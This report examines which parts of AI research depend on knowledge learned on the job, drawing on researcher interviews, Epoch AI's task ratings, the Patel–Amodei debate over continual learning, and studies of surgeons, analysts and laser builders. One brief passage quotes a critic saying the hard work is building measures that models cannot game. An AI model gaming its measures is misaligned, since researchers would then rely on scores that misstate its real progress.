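# Which parts of AI research work depend on skill learned on the job

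## The tasks of AI research and the kinds of knowledge they use

Machine learning research tries to find out, mostly by experiment, how to make AI models more capable, cheaper or safer. A researcher has an idea, writes code to try it, trains or tests a model, looks at the results and decides what to do next. People who join a laboratory keep getting better at this work for some time, partly because they learn about that particular laboratory. AI models now do a growing share of the same work, but they do not change while people use them, and some writers argue that this prevents them from holding a job at all. How much this limitation matters may well differ from task to task, because writing a program that loads data requires quite different knowledge from deciding which project deserves next month's computing budget.

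### Six tasks

David Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) reports hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers about their daily work and which parts of it AI might take over. Half of them had helped develop large language models at leading companies or on leading open-source projects. They described a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, with smaller loops inside it. For example, a bug found while coding an experiment needs its own hypotheses and tests. This section divides the work into six tasks, grouped slightly differently from Owen's diagram.

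| Task | What it involves | Outlook for automation in Owen's interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Turning a plan into working code, whether a first version of an experiment or a faster version of a system that already runs | Easier for first versions, unclear for speeding up mature systems |
| Debugging | Reproducing a fault, finding its cause and changing the code | Easier |
| Experiment design | Choosing the comparisons and measurements that would settle a question | Unclear |
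| Running and monitoring experiments | Getting jobs onto shared computers, watching them and repairing what breaks | Easier for watching, unclear for organising large jobs |
| Interpreting results | Deciding whether an outcome supports the hypothesis and what else could have produced it | Harder |
| Choosing directions | Picking the problems and projects that are worth months of work | Harder |

Planning and choosing a hypothesis seemed to take little separate time, though six of the eight researchers stressed how much depends on them. All eight described engineering and debugging as slow. One put debugging at about 70% of coding time, if everything after the first failure counts as debugging.

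All eight researchers expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation (coding and debugging) rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two expected agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a terminal and a code editor, to carry out experiments from a description in plain English. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. Owen noted in a shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), that they disagreed mostly about when engineering would be automated and hardly at all about which tasks mattered.

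Two years later, the forecast looks right about the direction of change but, for most of the eight, too cautious about its speed. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research staff at leading AI companies now delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding. Debugging has gone less smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

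Some interviewees' remarks concern local knowledge, the facts and skills that are useful mainly in one laboratory, project or codebase. One said that much of the job never appears in research papers because it consists of dealing with problems in large computing clusters. Another doubted that delegating the coding would help at all with truly new work. This researcher thought that writing the code oneself, and seeing every decision it requires, is part of how one later works out what went wrong. If that is right, researchers also learn by implementing, and a laboratory that delegates the coding may lose some of that learning, which its output figures do not measure.

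### Epoch AI's task list

Six tasks are too few for tracking automation. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, divides the work more finely. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database that economists use to study automation across roughly 1,000 American occupations. The O\*NET entry closest to an AI researcher begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything done at a computer.

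Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, divides into monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware of large clusters, and keeping the service that answers users stable. Epoch AI drew the tasks from published literature and brainstorming. It split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times, and made finer divisions where a task needs research taste, the skill of judging in advance which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. The decisions on the list include which experiment to run next and whether to commit a large amount of computing power to a project.

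Each task carries a rating for how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Helps now and then, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a broad request, while a person supervises and approves |
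| 5 | Works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and call them subjective. Companies have nonetheless adopted the scheme. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) relays figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The automation level was "collaborates" or higher for more than 90% of the work, and no measured part was fully autonomous. OpenAI reports its agents' success rates by the same task categories, but not their automation levels.

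A list like this corrects a bias in the evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect the generation and ranking of research ideas. But an automation rating records only how much of a task AI does. A task might be rated 2 because the model reasons poorly about experiments, or because nobody has told it how the laboratory's cluster works, and these problems would need different remedies.

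### What a frozen model has to work with

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that turn the text it receives into the text it produces. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly so that the model's output improves on a huge body of examples. After training, the developer normally stops adjusting them and releases the model. A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it, even over a thousand debugging sessions.

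The context does change. It includes everything the model has available to read for the task, such as code, documents, logs and notes from earlier sessions. Models can use information there that was never in their training, which researchers call in-context learning. If the context includes a page on how a laboratory names its experiments, the model will probably follow the convention, but it no longer has that information if the page is removed. Notes can carry some of what the model found from one session to the next, and developers could also keep updating the weights. Both count as continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, but the two techniques may well have different limits.

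One of Owen's interviewees made much the same distinction when asked about agents that could carry out "well-defined" experiments. The interviewee said the phrase could mean that the training data included similar examples, or that someone had supplied documentation as they would for a human colleague. The interviewee thought the training data would rarely include such examples for new research. Another interviewee warned that a model able to take in an entire code repository may still be unable to make good use of it.

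Some evidence suggests that current models gain little from practice. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. As of July 2026, Epoch AI saw little sign that they learned from their earlier attempts. A board game is very different from a laboratory, where an agent can run checks and consult colleagues' notes, so the result shows little more than that the worry is reasonable.

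### Three meanings of "learned on the job"

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist who stays upright, for example, usually cannot explain how. The term "tacit knowledge" grew out of this work and means knowledge that a person uses but has not written down, and perhaps could not. People arguing about AI and on-the-job learning often conflate unwritten knowledge that could be written down with knowledge that could not.

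**Local facts** are things that someone could write down, whether or not anyone has. *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on knowledge sharing in organisations, lists the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures and team conventions as examples of tacit knowledge. Most of these would fit in a paragraph. The paper collects mundane explanations for why they go unshared: employees are busy, do not know who would benefit, and have nothing to prompt them to share.

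Missing facts can still cause serious failures. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a coding agent that worked on software whose parts depended on an unwritten convention. The convention appeared nowhere in the request or in the source code that the agent could search. The agent submitted a tidy implementation that failed every test. Nothing had prompted it to look further, whereas a new employee might have asked a colleague.

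**Local skill** is harder to write down. An engineer who has watched one cluster for two years may be able to tell from the shape of a graph that a machine is about to fail, without being able to explain how. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) says that people acquire such knowledge by working beside more experienced colleagues, and that written instructions are never complete. A frozen model's weights don't contain this skill because it is specific to one workplace, and the skill is hard to supply in the model's context because people can't put it into words.

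**General research skill** is ability that a person gains over years and can take to another laboratory. It includes choosing a fair comparison and distrusting a result that looks too good. Studies of people who change employer can help show how much of this skill carries over. It may be as hard to put into words as local skill, but it is not tied to one place, so training on enough examples might put it into a model's weights.

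*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lends this some support. Spangher and colleagues gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, including whether maintainers accepted a proposed change to a codebase and whether a conference accepted a paper. They then tried to predict the judgements with programs that check the text, with written criteria that a language model applies, and with a model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes. The trained model did best. Across the software engineering tasks, written criteria and programs together missed between 8% and 28% of the shared preference, and in peer review the gap was among the largest of any field. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge, but the trained model evidently learned something about these communities' standards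 that the written criteria had not captured.

Skill at reading training logs is hard to classify. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), on reproducing machine learning papers, sorts the decisions that a paper leaves out into three groups. The first can be recovered from the code of related papers, and the second from conventions across the field. The third, which includes judging from training logs whether an implementation is correct, can be learned only by running the code and watching what it does. This last kind of knowledge resembles craft knowledge, but much of it may be the same in any laboratory, and an agent that can run code can also watch the logs.

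Most real tasks mix these kinds of knowledge. Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, classifies social scientists' work by how far it can be reduced to rules and how much tacit knowledge it needs. Zhang argues that every stage of a project includes some work that a researcher can delegate and some that they cannot. The argument is conceptual rather than experimental, but it probably holds for machine learning too. Debugging, for example, depends partly on logic and partly on knowing where the logs are.

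### A test for local knowledge

A poor score does not show which kind of knowledge is missing. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from their own workplace, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the output by the standard they expect of people. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard for an employee. The tasks require a model to gather context about the organisation, so missing local facts could explain part of the shortfall, but weak general skill could too.

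Comparisons between people can help to separate the two. A task depends on local knowledge, of a kind that a frozen model would struggle to obtain, if three things are true:

1. Newcomers do worse at it than insiders of equal general skill.
2. The gap closes over months on the job.
3. Good documents do not close the gap at once.

If newcomers match insiders from the start, the task depends on general skill. If they never catch up, the insiders were probably better researchers, or the laboratory had picked them for a talent that the comparison didn't measure. If a good set of documents removes the gap in an afternoon, the newcomers lacked local facts, and the same documents could go into a model's context.

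The last condition is the hardest to check because few laboratories have good documents. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) observes that research on organisational knowledge mostly assumes a reader who can interpret ambiguity, work around gaps and draw on what colleagues have said. A page that works well for a new employee may therefore be inadequate for an agent. If an agent fails when using such a page, the first explanation to consider is a problem with the page.

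A model can also be compared with a skilled outsider who has the same files and tools. If the outsider succeeds and the model fails, a lack of local information is probably not the model's main problem. If both fail where an insider succeeds, a lack of local knowledge is the more likely explanation.

### An invented example: the loss jumps

This example and its numbers are invented. A laboratory is three weeks into training a language model. The loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, has fallen smoothly to 2.10. On Tuesday the engineers replace the programming code in the training data with a newer collection. Within two hours the loss jumps to 2.35, and it stays there. Someone has to decide whether to go back to Monday's saved copy of the model or let the run continue.

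The cause is a quirk in the program that feeds data to the model. It strips the line breaks from any file without a language label, and the new collection stores its labels under a different name. The same thing happened last spring with another dataset.

A newcomer with ten years' experience elsewhere knows none of this, but does know the usual causes of a jump in loss. The new data may be damaged, or it may be harder to predict, which would raise the loss without making the model worse. A chip may also be failing, with the timing a coincidence. The newcomer measures the loss on a fixed set of ordinary prose that engineers had kept out of training, and finds it unchanged. Splitting the training loss by source shows that the whole rise comes from code. The newcomer then prints the text exactly as it reaches the model and sees whole programs run together on a single line. This takes a day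 and a half, much of it spent finding where the laboratory keeps things.

The insider remembers last spring, checks the labels and finds the answer in twenty minutes. The memory saves time but doesn't prove the cause, and an insider who always trusts it will eventually blame the labels when the real fault is a broken chip. This insider also has a feel for how the laboratory's models recover from bad data, and says that the run can continue once the labels are fixed, without going back to Monday's copy. When asked why, the insider says only that this run looks like the ones that recover.

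A frozen model with the logs can match the time of the data change to the time of the jump in about a minute, and can list the same possible causes as the newcomer. The logs don't record line breaks, so if the model has only the logs, it could wrongly conclude that the new code is just harder to predict and the run should continue. That conclusion would be consistent with all its evidence. With tools, it could run the newcomer's checks, though whether it would think to print the processed text depends on its general research skill. With last spring's incident report in its context, it could turn to the labels as quickly as the insider. Because the model is frozen, it will need a note about the fault when it comes back next year, while the newcomer will remember it.

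The three-part test would sort these differences. If the laboratory gives several newcomers the incident report and they too find the fault in twenty minutes, the search for the cause depended on a local fact, which a frozen model can be given in a page of text. If the same newcomers, with the reports in hand, still judge badly when to go back to a saved copy and get it right only after half a year of watching runs, that judgement is local skill. A model that starts every session with the same weights would have no obvious way to acquire it, short of notes far better than the insider's explanation. If the model has the same files and tools as the newcomer but never checks the loss on the prose kept out of training, the problem is its general research skill, and a document about the laboratory is unlikely to fix it.

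## The dispute over whether AI must learn on the job

Both sides accept that people learn at work and that a frozen model's weights do not change. They disagree about whether such a model can hold a job at all, and whether AI research is like other jobs. Most of the leading figures have argued their case in essays and long interviews, so the evidence is largely argument and personal experience.

### The case that workers have to keep learning

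Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on which AI researchers discuss their field, set out this case in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post online and help draft essays. These tasks are short and involve only text, so they should suit a language model, but Patel rated the results five out of ten. He was less concerned about the low rating than about having no way to raise it, since a user can only keep rewriting the model's instructions. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.

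Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by passing written feedback from one student to the next. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads what the teacher wrote and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no student would ever learn this way, however good the feedback became.

The saxophone analogy uses a physical skill, where written advice is weakest. Patel allowed that summaries might work better in software engineering, which is mostly text. Even there, he found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. This problem is milder than the saxophone student's, since one more sentence in the summary would have prevented it.

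Patel also noticed that models do learn within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that this emphasis on continual learning was correct. He said that if "artificial general intelligence" means already being able to do every job, people do not qualify, because they have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning. He therefore imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and quick but ignorant, whose makers send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial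 and error.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), goes further. In 2026 Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, discussed their new company, Oak Lab, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, an agent's knowledge is always approximate and has to be kept up to date, and a larger training set only postpones the problem. Sutton's talk *The Oak Architecture* describes a design in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own setting for how fast it changes. According to Patel's summary, Sutton thinks this kind of learning needs a new architecture, which would make today's language models obsolete. Patel himself sees a less sharp divide between imitating people and learning from experience.

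The big world argument is a good reason to expect that an agent needs fresh information, but it is less clear that the information must go into the weights. An agent that reads this morning's logs can know the current state of one training run, even if its weights were last updated six months ago.

### The case that reading may be enough

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that two existing methods might be enough, though he allowed that they might leave gaps. One is training on a great many tasks, which gives a model in advance much of the skill that a person picks up at work. The other is in-context learning, which Amodei called real but a little weaker and more short-lived than human learning on the job. A model can take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei also said that Anthropic was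 working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

Patel asked when a model would match a video editor who had worked on the show for six months. Amodei described a model that controls a computer, looks through past interviews and the history of edits, reads what viewers write, and asks Patel and the staff questions. Before starting the job, it would gather what an employee absorbs over months. Amodei guessed, at roughly even odds, that this was one to three years away.

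Amodei's main evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and that users seldom complain that Claude Code is unfamiliar with their codebase or hasn't worked at the company for a year. But Anthropic sells Claude Code, and user complaints don't reliably show why an agent failed. A user may blame a bad decision on the agent's judgement when the agent lacked a fact specific to the company or codebase.

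Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support, arguing that if reading the codebase replaces six months of getting to know it, then learning in context works. The two points are compatible, because reading may work well wherever people have written down what matters, and Patel doubts they have in most jobs.

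They also disagreed about how far context can grow. Patel said that context lengths rose from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly the same range, while users reported that models handled very long contexts badly. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory on the chips to serve them.

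Writers on AI forums have proposed a way around the limit. At the end of each task, the agent writes a few short notes that every later session will load, along with longer documentation that it can look up when necessary. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and the agent keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can use the notes and condense them. Developers could also train models to write useful notes, by rewarding a model when a fresh copy does well with them. But the model has to judge what a fresh copy would not already know, which is hard. The proposal is a plausible way to retain local facts, but less clearly a way to retain local skill, and only experiments can show how much the notes help.

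Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought that something else usually held models back. Models then failed at software tasks that take a person three hours, which he attributed to confusion and poor performance as agents. Frozen models have since become much better at such tasks, as one would expect if he was right. Greenblatt also thought that human learning differed from reinforcement learning only in degree. People judge more reliably than models whether something went well, and they learn more from each example. He expected AI research to be fully automated before models could match the best people at learning on the job.

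Others doubt that a new method is necessary. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thinks that larger systems will eventually become indistinguishable from human learners "for free". Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, takes the opposing view in the same article. He says a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it faces, and absorb the lesson without overwriting what it knew. A network trained only on new material can abruptly lose old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and this is a serious obstacle to updating the weights.

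### Why a laboratory may be an easier or a harder case

AI research has advantages over video editing. Its raw material is already on computers, as code, settings, training logs and messages between colleagues. Patel himself remarked to Amodei that an AI can read a company's entire message history in minutes and share what it learns with every other copy. A laboratory also controls the weights of its own models. In a reply to Patel's 2025 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, described how a company might retrain its model every week, and eventually every day, partly on records of its work. An AI company's customers usually have far less freedom to do this.

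Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job. It argues that an AI that excels only at AI research could invent a learning method that needs far fewer. On this view, a laboratory could do without models that learn on the job until its existing models had worked out how to make them learn that way.

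The main disadvantage for a model that doesn't learn on the job is that research methods are secret and change from month to month. Its training data stops before its release, and the best current techniques may not appear in any public paper. Even when discussing why long contexts go wrong, Amodei spoke "without getting too specific". People also seem to need time. In the interview with Sutskever, Patel guessed that new employees at Safe Superintelligence become a net benefit after about six months. He said this in passing and as an outsider, and we can't tell from it whether they spend those months learning facts, acquiring skill or waiting for computing time.

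Fast change also reduces the value of human experience. Two years of practice with a method are worth less once the laboratory has dropped it, and a model that reads this week's documents may then have lost less than an experienced researcher has. Secrecy is no barrier to a model that the laboratory runs itself and gives access to its files. The harder problem is probably that people write up a method only after it has settled down, if at all. When methods change every month, the documents will be most out of date about the newest work, which a person can learn by sitting near those who do it.

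### Patel's change of mind

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) still applied the general argument to AI research, calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would find the algorithm for general intelligence while lacking a child's basic learning abilities. The companies' behaviour seemed to confirm this. They were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, which Patel thought would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn on the job. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

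Patel (2026) announced a different conclusion on November 13, 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

Three months of debating the question had changed Patel's view, as had AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also cited evidence from the evaluation organisation METR of faster progress inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that this evidence led many other people to revise their forecasts.

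AI's success in mathematics doesn't by itself show that it can do AI research, because that success is lopsided. The philosopher Toby Ord had written that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that it had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He added that AI companies care less than mathematicians about new theory and more about changes that measurably improve a model, so patiently working through many well-defined ideas is worth more to them. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many had already recognised the value of its central component. The example offers some support for Patel's view, though the right combination of known ideas is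 easier to see afterwards.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, Patel (2026) repeats that missing learning abilities limit what models can do in most work. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he no longer infers from other jobs that the same limit holds for AI research, where he now sees many results that a computer can check. He expects AI that is strong mainly in research to produce AI that can learn as people do, which is close to what he found implausible a year earlier.

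Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objected that someone must first define the score that a model is to improve. She thinks most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that models cannot game. Patel replies by listing existing measures, beginning with the loss on text kept out of training. He also cites a study he funded of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and artificially generated text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This shows that the work needs little outside expertise, but it does not show that a model could choose the right measure by itself.

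Patel also proposes measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. This tests learning from experience, an ability he once thought a research AI would need and would now set as one of its goals.

### Erdil's longer forecast

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a November 27 discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

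Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that a feedback loop would run for long if better AIs kept finding ways to get more out of roughly fixed computing power and real-world data. He gives this as the reason for the difference, not learning on the job. Someone could therefore believe that frozen models will soon do nearly every research task and still share his forecast, if experiments and data remain scarce.

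Kokotajlo expects that once AI has taken over AI research, models will fairly quickly stop needing huge amounts of data and will learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. Like Patel, he treats this ability as a product of automated research.

### Questions of fact behind the dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments or a laboratory's own records could help to answer:

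1. **How much of what an experienced researcher knows is on record?** Amodei's imagined video editor depends on finding nearly everything in files or by asking. Patel's saxophone student has a complete set of notes and still can't play.
2. **Can a model that has read the record do what a practised person does?** Good notes might supply the facts behind a decision without the judgement. This matters most for tasks that depend on local skill.
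3. **What is missing when a model fails at research?** Greenblatt blamed weak general ability where Patel blamed the inability to learn. A skilled outsider with the same files would help to tell these apart.
4. **Does skill at problems with checkable answers carry over to the rest?** Amodei told Patel that it already does to a substantial degree, but kept a little doubt about tasks such as making a fundamental scientific discovery.
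5. **Do measurable scores cover enough of AI research?** If a quick, cheap experiment reliably predicts what will help a large model, persistent search could replace a good deal of experience. If it often misleads, somebody still has to know which small results to believe.

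## How well human skill travels between workplaces

When experienced people change employers, they keep their general skill, but much of their local knowledge stops being useful. The fall in their performance is therefore a rough measure of how much the old job depended on local knowledge. It is rough because people also leave colleagues and equipment behind, and because they choose when to move. The best studies are of heart surgeons, stock analysts and physicists.

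### General and firm-specific human capital

Economists use the term "human capital" for the knowledge and skills that make a worker more productive. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1994), a chapter first published in 1962, divides on-the-job training into two types. General training is useful at many firms. Becker's examples are a machinist trained in the army, who can later work for steel or aircraft firms, and a doctor trained at one hospital, who can work at others. Specific training raises productivity mainly at the firm that provides it, and economists call the result firm-specific human capital. The distinction depends on where knowledge is useful, not on whether it can be written down, so local facts and local skill are both firm-specific.

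Becker used the distinction to work out who pays for training. In a competitive labour market, other employers will bid up the wage of anyone with general skill until it equals what that person produces. The firm that did the training then gains nothing from it, so the trainee has to bear the cost by accepting lower pay:

wage during training = what the trainee could otherwise have produced − cost of training

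The cost of training includes the output lost while the trainee is learning. If someone could produce output worth 100 a day and a day's training costs 30, a trainee who bears that cost earns 70. Rivals have little reason to bid for firm-specific skill, so an employer can recover the cost of teaching it and may be willing to pay for the training. A laboratory that pays new researchers a full salary through months of low output may be paying for firm-specific training, or it may just be competing for scarce people.

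### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Becker's example of the doctor is less clear than it looks. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) studied more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. Most of the surgeons were contractors, and in an average quarter about 30% of them operated at more than one hospital. The nurses, technicians and other team members usually worked for a single hospital. Because the same surgeon worked at different hospitals within the same few months, growing experience could not explain a difference in performance between hospitals, whereas it can when people change jobs.

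Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's chance of dying in hospital, adjusting for how ill the patient was. They counted the bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter at that hospital and, separately, at all others. Doing about 18 more operations at the same hospital (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.34 percentage point lower chance of death, which was 1.8% for an average patient. Doing ten more elsewhere (also one standard deviation) was associated with a reduction of only 0.01 points, not distinguishable from zero. The estimate for operations elsewhere is imprecise, so some benefit may carry over, but the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

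One explanation is that surgeons and their teams grow familiar with each other, and experienced teams can work with very little speech. Another is that a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business has influence there and may get its best nurses and anaesthetists. To account for influence, Huckman and Pisano controlled for the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations. Practice at the hospital was still associated with fewer deaths, but the difference from practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, so influence probably explains some of the effect.

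The study also can't show whether surgeons learned to work well with a hospital's staff or worked well with them from the first day. It is therefore good evidence that the workplace matters, but the three-part test for local knowledge also requires evidence that months on the job close the gap, and the study is not good evidence of that.

The effect is fairly modest, so most of a surgeon's skill evidently travels between hospitals. Huckman and Pisano calculated that a surgeon with a 3% death rate who splits operations 60/40 between two hospitals could lower that rate to about 2.7% by doing them all at the main one. If every such surgeon in Pennsylvania did the same, there would be about 12 fewer deaths a year out of roughly 600.

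### Stock analysts who change banks

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) tracked 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars were analysts whom the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked among the top four in an industry, based on the votes of professional investors. When they moved to another bank, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. This happened even though analysts usually follow the same industry for the same clients after a move, and most stay in the New York area. In interviews on Wall Street, 85% of people said that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank.

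Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, found that the decline depended heavily on the kind of move:

| Move | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| To a bank with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| To a bank with equal capabilities | Decline lasting two years |
| To a bank with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
| Alone | Among the largest declines |
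| With other members of the team | No significant decline, even in the long term |

The two-year decline is the best evidence here that performance depends on local knowledge. Banks with equal capabilities presumably offered similar data and support, so the newcomers mainly had to get to know the new systems and people, and they recovered as they did. Colleagues who resented a star's pay sometimes withheld information, which may explain some of the delay.

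Analysts who moved with their colleagues kept up their performance, even though they knew no more about the new bank's systems than those who moved alone. This suggests a cause other than knowledge of the systems, presumably that the colleagues already knew how to work together. Another possible explanation is that banks hired whole teams only for analysts with unusually good prospects.

Tools mattered too. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have obtained in under an hour. The analyst then found that the new bank did not have the industry data needed for a spreadsheet, a gap that a guide to the bank would not have filled.

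The rankings are an imperfect measure of skill. Investors also voted on service and accessibility, so an analyst who lost a strong sales force could fall in the rankings while making equally good forecasts. The interviews also give a reason not to judge portability by pay. Star analysts earned $2 million to $5 million a year in a market where most people overestimated how well their performance would carry over to a new firm. High salaries for AI researchers who change laboratories would also mainly reflect what employers believe about portability.

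### Building a laser from written accounts

The surgeons and analysts moved in person. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins (1974) studied what happens when laboratories have only documents to work from. He followed attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. In two cases, people tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

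This is weaker evidence than it looks that research skill can't be written down, because some of what the builders lacked could have been. Scientists withheld some details from competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles always gave enough detail to prove the result but never enough for others to repeat it. Other facts were missing because nobody knew they mattered. For example, one laser worked only because of the inductance of its transformer, an electrical property that builders then thought unimportant.

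One laboratory could not machine its laser's electrodes to the exact curves its source had specified. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked. One sentence would have been enough to share this, and Collins estimated that doing so would have saved the first laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000.

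One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up. Even experienced builders had not fully mastered the skill, since their large lasers worked perhaps one day in five. Collins warned that the case was not typical of science, because the field was new and involved physical apparatus. A laboratory can copy software exactly, however, and an agent can run it to see whether it works. A frozen model that had only published papers would be in much the same position as the failed builders. If it worked inside the laboratory, it would also have the code, but it would still lack the facts whose importance nobody had noticed.

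*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists spent years trying to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which indicates how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Collins again stressed personal contact between scientists, but also suggested that a small addition to experimental reports would help others reproduce the findings.

### How long new software engineers take

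Software engineering is closer to AI research than surgery is, and there is some evidence on how quickly newcomers improve. Zhou and Mockus (2010), in *Developer fluency*, counted the tasks that developers completed each month. The number levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months in a large one. After adjusting for task difficulty, they found that productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured. The developers' work also became steadily more important to customers, the team and the whole system.

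How long it takes to become "fully productive" therefore depends on how productivity is measured. Newcomers finish tasks at a normal rate fairly soon, but they keep improving at difficult work for years. Some of the later improvement may be general skill that they could use in other workplaces. Managers also give important tasks to people they trust, and earning that trust may take longer than learning to do the tasks.

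Engineers' own estimates are similar to the shorter figures. The people interviewed for *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) felt settled in after two to six months, and those with little or no work experience generally needed at least another month. General experience seems to help people learn a new workplace faster, which is an encouraging sign that a capable model could learn one quickly too.

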